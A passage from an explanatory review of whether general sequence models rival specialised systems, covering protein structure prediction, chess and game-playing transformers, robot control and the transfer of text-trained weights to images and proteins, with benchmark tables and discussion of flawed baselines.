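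To predict full structures, Lin and colleagues built ESMFold, which feeds the internal numbers of a 3-billion-weight ESM-2 into a specialised folding module. This module keeps a running estimate for every pair of amino acids, and its final, geometric component computes the positions of the atoms. In a small version of ESMFold, removing the language model lowered accuracy from 0.74 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, while keeping it but removing most of the folding module lowered accuracy to 0.66. Both therefore contribute, the general language model more than the tailored folding module.

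The training data for ESMFold's folding module included about 325,000 structures from experiments and 12 million predicted by AlphaFold2, the system ESMFold competes with. ESMFold was only slightly less accurate when trained without the AlphaFold2 predictions.

The table compares the two approaches. The 2022 scores are from Lin and colleagues. The 2026 scores for single proteins are from *Biological molecules as language*, an article on ESMC's successor to ESMFold, and those for antibodies are from Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*. TM-score and lDDT both measure how close a predicted structure is to the real one, with 1 as a perfect match.

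| Test | Language-model system | AlphaFold, with alignments |
|---|---|---|
| Recent structures, 2022 (TM-score) | ESMFold: 0.83 | AlphaFold2: 0.88 |
| Hard competition targets, 2022 (TM-score) | ESMFold: 0.68 | AlphaFold2: 0.85 |
| Single proteins, 2026 (lDDT) | ESMFold2, sequence only: 0.85 | AlphaFold3: 0.89 |
| Single proteins, 2026 (lDDT) | ESMFold2, with alignments: 0.89 | AlphaFold3: 0.89 |
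| Antibodies bound to their targets, 2026 (share of acceptable predictions) | ESMFold2, sequence only: 50% | AlphaFold3: 47% |

In 2022, AlphaFold2 was clearly more accurate than ESMFold, especially on hard targets, and ESMFold's main advantage was speed. ESMFold predicted the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids in 14 seconds on one GPU, about a sixth of the time AlphaFold2 took, even without counting AlphaFold2's search for related sequences.

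By May 2026 the two approaches performed equally well on single proteins when ESMFold2 also received alignments. It scored 0.04 lower without them, so alignments still provide information that the language model hasn't fully learned. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* recommends alignments for harder proteins. On antibodies, ESMFold2 did slightly better than the other approach even without alignments.

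AlphaFold3 may not be ESMFold2's strongest rival, though. In *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, MIT computational biologist Sergey Ovchinnikov told Scientific American that the DeepMind spin-off Isomorphic Labs had already made large gains on interacting proteins with a proprietary model. He also said that Biohub had not compared ESMFold2 with some strong open models.

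ESMFold2 is also a hybrid. Its structure predictor is a diffusion model built for molecules, which Biohub trained on top of the finished ESMC network. The 2026 results therefore show that a general sequence model makes a very good component of a specialised system, but not that it can replace such a system.

### Evolutionary statistics or physics

The evidence suggests that structure prediction with ESM-2 relies more on memory of protein families than on knowledge of the forces that fold a chain. On the 18 hard targets whose sequences ESM-2 predicted well (perplexity below 7), ESMFold was about as accurate as AlphaFold2. On a target with a perplexity of 16.6, ESMFold's TM-score was 0.64, compared with 0.93 for AlphaFold2.

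*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) starts from a consistent error by structure predictors. Some genes produce several versions of a protein, and a version may lack part of the usual chain. The predictors gave such versions the structure of a fragment of the whole protein, as if the missing part made no difference to the rest. We would expect this error from a network that has learned which short stretches of sequence go together, but a model of the physics should account for the missing part.

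A similar doubt applies to proteins with few known relatives. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University told Scientific American that his team had found the first ESMFold rather poor at unusual structures, and that his biggest question was how well ESMFold2 handles them.

The result is just as relevant to the specialisation claim, because a general design found co-evolution, the signal specialists had used for years, in raw sequences without an alignment. But relying on co-evolution limits how far the learned bias should extend beyond the protein families in the training data.

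### Convolutional networks do about as well

Convolutional networks caught up with transformers on images once both had enough data and compute, and something similar happened with proteins. Yang, Fusi and Lu (2023), in *Convolutions are competitive with transformers for protein sequence pretraining*, trained a family of convolutional networks called CARP to predict masked amino acids. CARP matched transformers on this task across a wide range of sizes. It was also competitive, and occasionally better, on later tasks such as predicting protein structure and the effects of mutations. The compute a convolutional network needs grows only in proportion to the length of the protein chain, whereas a transformer's grows faster.

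This is a little surprising, because small filters seem poorly suited to contacts between distant positions. But a deep stack of filters can connect distant positions, since each layer widens the stretch of sequence that affects a given position.

Architecture does matter to some extent. Rives and colleagues also tested LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sequence step by step. An LSTM with 113 million weights had a perplexity of 13.5, and a transformer with fewer than half as many weights did better, at 11.8. So at least two general designs work well on proteins, and a third, the LSTM, works less well. The transformer's success is therefore evidence for the training method more than for the architecture.

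Predicting hidden tokens also seems to help. *Training compute-optimal protein language models* (2024) compared this with next-token prediction on contacts and found that hidden-token prediction did better. A likely reason is that next-token prediction can use position 12 to predict position 57 but not the reverse.

### Where more pretraining stops helping

Besides predicting structure, biologists use these networks to predict the temperature at which a protein unfolds, where in the cell it ends up, or whether a mutation improves it. In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) ran 370 experiments to find out whether pretraining helps with such tasks and why.

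Li and colleagues fitted simple linear models to the internal numbers from ESM and CARP networks for ten tasks. Their controls address two of the rival explanations for apparent weight transfer. One control used the same architecture with random weights. Another shuffled the pretrained weights, which preserves their overall sizes but destroys what the network had learned. They also compared small with large networks, early with late layers and, for CARP, early with late stages of pretraining.

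| Tasks | Did pretraining beat the controls? | Did further pretraining help? |
|---|---|---|
| Local structure (three test sets) | Yes | Yes |
| Melting temperature, location in the cell and three tests of mutations | Yes | No |
| Two harder tests of mutations | No | No |

Only the local structure tasks, in which the model predicts whether each amino acid belongs to a helix, a strand or a loop, kept improving with better pretraining. In the middle group, most of the benefit came from the first three to five layers, even in networks with more than 30 layers. Larger networks did better on three of these five tasks, but on two of those three, enlarging networks with random weights improved results by similar amounts. Li and colleagues found little difference between ESM and CARP in any of these results.

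The use of simple linear models is a limitation because fine-tuning the whole network often gives better results, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their cut-offs for counting a task as improving were also arbitrary. One of the two tasks in the last row had only about 400 training examples, which may be too few for any method. Still, the tasks in the middle row had room for improvement, since fully fine-tuned networks did better on them.

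Later findings are mostly consistent with this. Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025), in *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*, tested ESM-style networks on several biological datasets and found that larger networks did not necessarily do better.

Mutation effects are the clearest case of a reversal. A protein language model can score a mutation without further training by comparing the probability of the new amino acid with that of the old one. In the invented family, when position 57 is E, the network gives K a probability of 90% at position 12 and E a probability of 10%. A change from K to E at position 12 therefore scores ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, which marks it as harmful.

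Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, report that performance declines beyond a certain network size, although one would expect larger networks to give better scores. They found that a network's size, its training data and chance can all make its probabilities match fitness, meaning how well the protein works, less closely.

A variation on the charge example shows how this can happen. Suppose that K–E and E–K are equally good, but a database holds 900 proteins with K–E and only 100 with E–K, because biologists have sequenced one group of bacteria more than others. A network that fits the database perfectly will rate K–E nine times as probable as E–K. It will predict hidden amino acids better than a network that rates the two pairs as equal, but judge mutations worse. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that protein language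 models do assign higher probabilities to proteins from species that are common in sequence databases.

The newer results therefore largely agree with the earlier ones. Biohub still reports that larger ESMC networks improve structural accuracy, but structure is the area where Li and colleagues also found that scale helps.

### A method from text, without the weights

The word "language" in "protein language model" refers only to the method. The ESM networks reuse the architecture and pretraining objective of text models, but they start from random weights and train on proteins, so they contain nothing learned from English. To test whether text-trained weights help with proteins, researchers have fine-tuned the text model GPT-2 to classify protein folds. Models similar to ESM have worked less well on DNA, so a biological alphabet does not guarantee success.

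Weights trained to fill in missing amino acids also help to predict protein structure, and the shuffled-weight control is fairly strong evidence of this for the local structure tasks. But this is transfer within the protein domain, between tasks on the same kind of data.

Protein results are evidence against the strong reading of the specialisation claim. An architecture designed for translating sentences recovered the contacts in folded proteins better than an established method made for the purpose. The weaker reading, that tailoring always brings some advantage, has more support from proteins than from images. Alignments still improve ESMFold2 on single proteins, and the best systems all have components made for molecular geometry.

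The tasks that gain little from further pretraining may need a different pretraining objective. CARP and ESM have different architectures but similar weaknesses, which suggests that their shared objective is the cause. Li and colleagues argue for new pretraining tasks but doubt that most existing alternatives would help, because these also train networks to reconstruct natural sequences.

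## Board games, video games and robot control

In games and robotics, a network's output changes its next input. A bad chess move leads to positions that a better player would avoid, so small errors can grow. Researchers have long studied such problems in a separate field, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, usually by trial and error. The field has its own algorithms, so one might expect the specialisation claim to hold here if it holds anywhere.

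### Turning play into a sequence

Engineers can avoid trial and error by training a network on recordings of earlier play, a method called offline reinforcement learning. Each step of a recording contains a state (what the player observes), an action and a reward.

The Decision Transformer, a design from 2021, replaces each reward with the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. Suppose a game lasts three steps and gives rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The returns-to-go are 3, 3 and 2, so the network receives this sequence:

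3, state 1, action 1, 3, state 2, action 2, 2, state 3, action 3

The network learns to predict each action from everything before it in the sequence. Even recordings of bad play are useful, because they show which actions go with low returns. To get good play, the user starts the sequence with a high target return and lets the network supply the actions. After each step, the program reduces the target by the reward just received.

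Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, left rewards out of the sequence and used them only to select good recordings. Their network, Gato, receives observations and actions in order of time, in these forms:

- Text becomes one of 32,000 word pieces.
- Images become patches, as in the Vision Transformer.
- Button presses become whole numbers.
- Continuous values, such as the force on a robot's joint, are scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and sorted into 1,024 equal ranges. Each range has its own token, numbered from 32,000 upwards, so a force of zero gets a number near 32,512.

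Gato is trained to reduce only its errors on text and actions. Many tasks look alike at the start, so Gato usually also receives part of a successful demonstration to show it what to do.

### A transformer trained on a chess engine's judgements

For chess, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used a simpler format. Their network receives a single position and not the game that led to it. The method has four steps:

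1. Take 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess, and extract the positions.
2. For every legal move in every position, let the chess engine Stockfish 16 search for 0.05 seconds and estimate the chance of winning. This gives 15.3 billion estimates, equivalent to about 24 years of continuous engine time.
3. Write the position as 77 characters, add a token for the move, and train a transformer to predict which of 128 equal ranges the estimate falls into.
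4. In play, run the network once for each legal move and choose the move with the highest predicted value.

The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign in lost positions where programs play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

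Memorisation can't explain this strength, because almost every game soon reaches a position that no one has played before. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions were in the training data.

The table compares it with other systems, using ratings from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran. DeepMind's AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, learned by playing against themselves.

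| Player | Searches ahead in play? | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer is rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, so it would be expected to score less than 10% of the points in a match between them. Larger networks and more data both helped, but Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether further scaling would close the gap.

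Two weaknesses come from judging each position separately. The network's input leaves out earlier moves, so it can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. Also, when several moves all lead to a certain win, they get the same top score, and the network may switch between plans without finishing any of them. The team let Stockfish choose the move in such positions, so the play was not entirely free of search.

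Nearly all of the chess knowledge came from Stockfish, which evaluated every move in positions taken from human games. Ruoss and colleagues also trained three small networks, each on a different kind of label but with the same number of examples. The two trained on winning chances were rated about 250 points higher than the one trained only on Stockfish's preferred moves. They note that a network trained this way is unlikely to play much better than Stockfish. So the experiment shows that a general architecture can compress the results of a specialised search into one fixed calculation that works on new positions, but not that the architecture could have learned to play well without that search.

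Self-play provides better evidence of that. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a Leela transformer network with one token for each of the 64 squares. It learned through self-play combined with search, and it plays at grandmaster level even without search.

Other designs besides the transformer also work for chess, as they do for images and proteins. The Leela network in the table is convolutional and slightly outperforms the best transformer from Ruoss and colleagues. In a small test, they found that a plain convolutional network solved 17.3% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for a transformer, but they had not tuned the convolutional network much.

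Tailoring a model to chess still improves its play. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, presents transformers with chess-specific changes. Ruoss and colleagues report that these beat their own plain transformers of similar size while using less computation. The strongest player, Stockfish, is also the most specialised. It was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a standard engine rating list from April 2026, cited in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

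### One set of weights for hundreds of tasks

Unlike the chess network, which does only one task, Gato is a single transformer, with 1.2 billion weights, trained jointly on 604 tasks. These include playing Atari video games, controlling simulated robots and a real robot arm, captioning images and holding conversations. About 85% of its training data came from control tasks, mostly recordings of specialist programs that had each learned a task by reinforcement learning.

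Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a specialist's performance. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. This was impressive breadth for 2022, but a score of 50% can still mean poor play, and on Atari the specialists that produced the training data remained better.

A fairer comparison is between networks with the same architecture but different training data. Reed and colleagues trained a network of Gato's size on 51 Atari games alone. It beat the average human score on 44 of them, while Gato reached that level on 23. Training on everything else evidently made Gato worse at Atari. Reed and colleagues think a larger network might avoid this, but they had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time. Their experiment doesn't show whether the network was too small or the domains really conflict.

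They also tested weight transfer on four tasks left out of the training data. They compared networks with 364 million weights that had been pretrained on all the data, only on the new task's domain, only on text and images, or not at all. Each network then trained on a limited number of demonstrations of the new task.

| New task | Best starting point | Effect of pretraining on text and images only |
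|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All data | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | All data, by a small margin | Worse than training from scratch |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Own domain already close to the maximum | Helped |
| Boxing, an Atari game | Training from scratch | No benefit |

On the first two tasks, adding data from other domains to the task's own data helped, but text and images alone did not. Neither task uses images as input. The apple task does, and its scenes look fairly natural, which may be why captioned photographs helped there. In boxing, no form of pretraining helped, not even on other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game looks too different from the rest of the data.

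Gato's best transfer result came from a real robot arm. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a baseline trained from scratch. But the transfer was between very similar tasks, since Gato's pretraining had included thousands of recordings of robot arms stacking red blocks on blue ones. The team also added simulated examples of the new task during fine-tuning.

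### Wikipedia and random sequences

In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) tested transfer between much less similar domains. They pretrained a small transformer on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned it as a Decision Transformer to control simulated walking and hopping robots. The control tasks involve no language, only numbers for positions, speeds and forces.

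On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the Wikipedia network averaged 78.3 and the language model GPT-2 averaged 80.1, compared with 74.7 for a Decision Transformer trained from scratch. Pretraining also shortened the later training, from 2 hours and 47 minutes to 36 minutes for the small network on the hopping robot. A network pretrained to predict the pixels of images scored only 3.7. Reid and colleagues took this pattern as a hint of "some underlying universal structure" that language and recorded behaviour share.

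If the result is right, it would be strong evidence against the specialisation claim, but the comparison behind it has weaknesses. It used baseline scores copied from an earlier paper, ran only three random seeds, and gave the paper's own networks extra help, such as a training term that pulled the robot inputs towards the network's representations of words.

They lacked a control pretrained on data with no meaning. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by researchers at New York University's campuses in Shanghai and Abu Dhabi, supplied one. The researchers generated sequences from a Markov chain, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Their chain had 100 possible tokens, and they chose the probabilities at random. They also tried tokens drawn independently and uniformly, which contain no pattern. The averages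 below cover 12 datasets with 20 random seeds each.

| Pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Independent random tokens | 71.3 |
| Random Markov chain | 73.6 |

Pretraining on Wikipedia helped, but pretraining on random tokens from a Markov chain helped at least as much and took only a quarter as many steps. Pretraining on sequences in which each token depended on several earlier ones, as words do, gave no further improvement.

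The same approach worked for conservative Q-learning, a quite different method that estimates the value of each action and here used a simple network without attention. Its average score rose from 78.0 to 84.9 after pretraining on random sequences of states and actions, and to 83.7 when those sequences had no pattern.

The researchers doubt that useful features carried over, and suspect that pretraining made the later optimisation smoother. This seems the best explanation, since independent random tokens contain nothing to learn except that all tokens are equally likely. The result resembles the finding that strings of repeated letters improved image generation more than real text did. It removes the main reason to think that a network learns anything about walking from pretraining on Wikipedia. But it doesn't identify what changed in the weights, or rule out that language could help with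 tasks where its content matters, such as following instructions.

### Newer generalists for games and robots

Recent game-playing networks cover far more games than Gato did, but the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns that a network that plays one game well may not transfer to another. Games differ in their appearance, their goals and what each button does.

*Game-TARS* (2025) addresses the problem of differing buttons by describing all actions in one common format based on general device controls. Its developers started with a model that already handled text and images, then trained it further on more than 20,000 hours of play and other data. *NitroGen* (2026) instead extracts players' actions automatically from 40,000 hours of public video covering more than 1,000 games. On games outside its training data, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms,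 than that of networks trained from scratch. This is the right baseline, although the 52% is the best case, not the average. The contrast with Gato's failure on boxing suggests that training on a wide range of games makes transfer easier.

Similarity to the training data probably matters as well. *D2E* (2025) trained a network on many games to infer which keys a player was pressing. The network was 63% accurate on *Battlefield 6*, which was not in its training data, and matched or slightly beat a network trained specially for that game. The training data did include similar shooting games.

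Robot control is a cleaner test of joint training because researchers can compare one shared network with a specialist for each machine or task. The specialist usually performs slightly better. *Being-H0.5* (2026) reports this pattern on real robots, though the shared network sometimes did better when tasks overlapped a lot. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), specialists were also slightly better on average, but one joint run over 16 tasks needed 2.9 times fewer training steps than 16 separate runs for a similar improvement.

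Joint training can also be a good first stage. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) trained one network to control 12 humanoid robots. The network earned about 85% of the specialists' rewards, but after fine-tuning on a single robot, it earned about 10% more than that robot's specialist. The shared weights were therefore a better starting point than random ones.

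Negative transfer is common too. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) found that pooling data from five sources lowered success on real robots by 10.8 percentage points, because the robots' bodies differ. Giving less weight to unsuitable examples partly offset the loss. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), four-legged robots seemed to benefit from each other's data, while two-legged robots, which had few similar machines in the collection, did much worse than when trained alone. Joint training was harmful only when much of the data came from poor performances, and with expert data the joint networks learned as well as the separate ones.

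In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), researchers trained small add-ons that correct the actions of an existing robot controller, and varied the number of training tasks. With two training tasks, success on those tasks rose from 18% to about 90%, but success on 18 other tasks fell from about 23% to between 1% and 20%, depending on which of three methods they used. Increasing the number of training tasks to 16 and then 112 reduced the harm under all three methods. If each task needed its own learner, adding tasks should have increased the interference.

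### Language models that control robots

In 2026, general language models began to control robots without fine-tuning for it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this with a simulated humanoid that has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could save notes and code. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details, starting each with only those files. The model's weights stayed fixed, so anything it learned about the robot had to be in the files.

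OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart. All the models could walk to a goal, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. Across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

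Results on real machines are similar. The robotics company XDOF tested models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of trials, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The new model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in that test.

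Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems across many robot benchmarks. In November 2026, language models held the first two places, ahead of every architecture designed for robot control. This is strong evidence against the specialisation claim, even on its weaker reading. The success is very different from that in the Wikipedia experiment, because these models can read instructions, interpret camera images and write programs, which turns much of the robot's task into a problem in domains they already handle. Outsiders can't tell how much robot data their training included, so the extent of the transfer is unclear.

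The result also depends on what connects the model to the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports a similar division. GPT-6 Astra followed navigation instructions successfully 92% of the time but struggled to coordinate fingers around an object. With pretrained whole-body controllers, it beat the baseline methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks.

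Speed is one reason to keep the specialised part. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* points out that a language model takes a long time between commands. Balance and grip need constant correction. In Galbot's tests on one set of gripper tasks, direct control by the language model used about 23 million tokens per run, and sharing the work with a network trained for robot control reduced that to about 12 million.

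## Language-trained weights applied to images, sound and proteins

The language models that control robots can draw on written instructions, camera images and code. A stricter test of weight transfer is to give a network trained on text data that contains no words. Researchers have tried this with photographs, sound recordings and protein sequences, and their conclusions depend heavily on the baseline they chose.

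### The frozen GPT-2 experiment

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, started from GPT-2, a language model with 12 layers and about 120 million weights. They froze its attention layers and feed-forward networks, which contain most of those weights. For each new task they trained only four small parts:

- a new input layer, which turns each token into a list of 768 numbers
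- a new output layer, which turns the last token's final list into a prediction
- the position numbers
- the layer norm parameters, which rescale and shift the numbers inside each layer

These parts make up about 0.1% of the network, and none of them lets one token influence another. Any calculation that combines two pixels or two amino acids must therefore use attention weights learned from text.

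The team used seven tasks:

- **Bit memory.** The network receives five strings of 1,000 bits, then one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and has to restore it.
- **Bit XOR.** It compares two five-bit strings and marks the positions where they differ.
- **ListOps.** It works out nested operations on digits, such as the maximum of 4, 3 and the minimum of 2 and 3.
- **MNIST.** It identifies handwritten digits.
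- **CIFAR-10.** It sorts small photographs into ten categories, receiving each one as 64 patches.
- **Pixel CIFAR-10.** It does the same with grey versions of the photographs, receiving each one as a sequence of 1,024 single pixels.
- **Protein folds.** It assigns an amino acid sequence to one of 1,195 folds. The test proteins come from evolutionary groups that are missing from the training data.

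Lu and colleagues reported that the frozen network did about as well as transformers trained in full on each task, but their comparisons were loose. On CIFAR-10, the frozen network had 36 layers and scored 72.1%, while the fully trained one scored 70.3% and had only three layers because deeper ones were hard to train. For ListOps, pixel CIFAR-10 and protein folds, the team took the scores for fully trained transformers from other papers.

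The controls are more informative because they keep the same freezing procedure and change only where the frozen weights come from. One control uses random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as GPT-2's. The table leaves out bit XOR, which every version solved perfectly.

| Task | Text (GPT-2) | Random | Random, matched to GPT-2's statistics | Bit memory task | Images (Vision Transformer) |
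|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100% | 75.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 34.3% | 37.4% | 35.4% | 37.4% |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 91.7% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% | 61.7% | 56.5% | 62.6% | 72.5% |
| Pixel CIFAR-10 | 38.6% | 36.1% | 33.1% | 36.7% | 43.0% |
| Protein folds | 12.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% | 7.8% | 7.5% |

The most surprising result is on proteins, where text-trained weights beat random ones by 3.4 points and image-trained weights did worse than random. Lu and colleagues suggest that protein sequences resemble language because both are built from discrete units with a kind of grammar. But random weights with statistics matched to the text-trained ones reached 11.0%, half of the 3.4-point gain, even though they contain nothing about grammar.

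Image-trained weights did best on the photographs, and text-trained weights came second. Matching the random weights' statistics to GPT-2's made them perform worse here, so the sizes of GPT-2's weights can't explain its advantage on images.

Architecture also accounts for much of the performance. A frozen, randomly initialized LSTM scored 43.5% on CIFAR-10, even with several transformer features added, compared with 61.7% for the frozen random transformer.

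### What a tuned learning rate changed

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lu and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 on every task except protein folds, where they found that 0.0001 worked better. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (2021), Rothermel, Li and colleagues reran four of the tasks at rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, with three random seeds each. They used separate validation data to choose the best rate for each version.

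A learning rate of 0.001 is just below the point where accuracy collapses in networks whose weights can all change. Frozen networks tolerate this rate better, so the original experiment unintentionally favoured freezing. For example, GPT-2 scored 21.0% on pixel CIFAR-10 when Lu and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights, but full fine-tuning with a tuned learning rate raised the score to 67.8%.

Rothermel and colleagues also repaired the ListOps data. The original code truncated problems at 512 tokens, although some ran to 2,000, and dropped the closing brackets, which made the long problems unsolvable.

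| GPT-2 version | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Pixel CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Text-trained weights, frozen | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Random weights, all trained | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Text-trained weights, all fine-tuned | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

On all four tasks, the frozen language model now scores lower than a model trained fully from scratch, by more than 11 points on ListOps and CIFAR-10. When all the weights can change, text pretraining clearly helps only on pixel CIFAR-10, where it adds 5.8 points. It adds 0.3 points on MNIST and makes no real difference on ListOps or CIFAR-10.

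Part of the original finding held up in the rerun, where frozen text-trained weights beat frozen random weights on every task, including by 10.5 points on pixel CIFAR-10. Training on text evidently makes the attention layers more useful for pixels. However, the rerun did not test random weights with the same statistics as the trained ones, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from learned structure.

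By the end of training on pixel CIFAR-10, the fully fine-tuned language model classified 91.0% of its training images correctly, compared with 74.1% for the network trained from scratch. The language model also matched the frozen model's accuracy after 53,000 steps, while the network trained from scratch took 180,000. The pretrained weights seem to make the training data easier to fit, which is also the most likely explanation for the gains from pretraining on Wikipedia in robot control.

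Rothermel and colleagues did not retest protein folds because the released code didn't support that task, so their results neither confirm nor refute the comparison of 12.7% with 9.3%. That comparison seems to rest on a single training run for each version.

### The trouble with from-scratch baselines

*Investigating Pre-trained Language Models on Cross-Domain Datasets* (Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger gain. On ListOps, four pretrained language models averaged 58.7%, while transformers trained from scratch averaged 29.0%. The abstract presents this as evidence of general knowledge and a step towards general AI.

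The two averages are not comparable, for several reasons:

- Ballout and colleagues did not train the baseline networks. They averaged published scores for ten transformer variants, some of which had scored below 20%.
- The pretrained models in the average worked on problems of 200 to 500 tokens, while the published scores are for problems of 500 to 2,000 tokens. This probably matters little, since one model, T5, scored about the same on both.
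- The pretrained models have different architectures from the baselines, and most are far larger than the networks behind the published scores.

GPT-2 allows a closer comparison. It scored 43.2% on the shorter problems in this experiment, while Rothermel and colleagues got 57.6% on the full-length problems from a GPT-2 with random initial weights. T5 scored higher than either, with 64.2% on the full-length problems, but without a T5 trained from scratch there is no way to tell how much of that score comes from training on text.

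Ballout and colleagues also argue that replacing GPT-2's input layer was a mistake in the original experiment, and that keeping the language model's own representations of whole numbers is crucial. Their fully fine-tuned GPT-2 reached 62.0% on pixel CIFAR-10, compared with 21.0% in the original experiment. But the learning-rate sweep produced a higher score, 67.8%, so the learning rate is probably the better explanation, at least for that task. On protein folds, their fine-tuned T5 reached 14.2%, compared with 9% for training from scratch, but the 9% figure again came from an earlier paper.

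Even a carefully tuned baseline can be misleading. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, point out that a pretrained network has been trained on other data and has also been trained to predict parts of its input, while a network trained from scratch on a classification task learns only from the labels.

To separate the two, they used no outside data. They pretrained transformers on the task's own training inputs, by either masked prediction or next-token prediction, and then trained them on the labels. With the same architecture, accuracy on ListOps rose from 36.4% to about 60%. The gains remained when the versions with and without pretraining used the same amount of computation.

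The ListOps gain is odd, because the digits in each problem are random and the network can rarely infer a hidden digit. The gain suggests that pretraining can help without teaching a network much about the content of the data.

Amos and colleagues also compared Pythia, a small language model pretrained on text, with a copy that had random weights. The pretrained model scored only 1.9 points higher on ListOps (43.1% to 41.2%) but almost 15 points higher on pixel CIFAR-10. The table collects the pixel CIFAR-10 results.

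| Network | From scratch | Pretrained on text | Pretrained on the task's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark transformer (Amos and colleagues) | 42.4% | | 76.0% |
| Pythia, 70 million weights (Amos and colleagues) | 52.6% | 67.4% | |
| GPT-2 (Rothermel and colleagues) | 62.0% | 67.8% | |
| Larger transformer with a newer position method (Amos and colleagues) | 75.0% | | 86.0% |

Scores for models trained from scratch range from 42.4% to 75.0%, a wider spread than any gain from text pretraining. Depending on the baseline chosen, a researcher could report anything from a 25-point gain from language to a 7-point loss. Text pretraining does help in the two rows that show the same architecture with and without it. But pretraining only on the task's own images, fewer than 50,000 small pictures, gives higher scores than pretraining on text.

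### Newer transfers from text to images

Later work extends the result to larger images. *Better Together* (2025) initialized a Vision Transformer with weights from the transformer layers of BERT, a language model trained by masked prediction. On ImageNet, this network did better than one trained from scratch, whether all the weights were trained or the transferred layers stayed frozen.

The paper credits the "semantic knowledge" of language models, on the theory that text and images reflect the same underlying world. That may be right, but beating ordinary random weights doesn't show it, because weights that merely train more easily would also beat them. In the same paper, audio classification improved when the network also trained on images or text unrelated to the recordings, and it improved most with both.

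*Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) reports that fine-tuning language-trained weights directly on images does not reliably work. It proposes first training the network on images with random labels. This intermediate stage makes the later adaptation more stable, and applying it to only part of the network can be enough.

Random labels contain no information about what is in a picture, so this stage can't teach the network to recognise anything. It presumably adapts the weights to the kind of numbers that images produce. This is further evidence that a mismatch in format, as well as content, limits transfer from text.

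The evidence is still limited. *Rethinking Cross-Modal Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning on kinds of data the model saw in pretraining, and much less on new kinds, such as complex physics problems.

### How a predictor becomes a compressor

All of these experiments train at least a few weights on the new data. Researchers can use compression to test a language model on images and sound without changing any of its weights.

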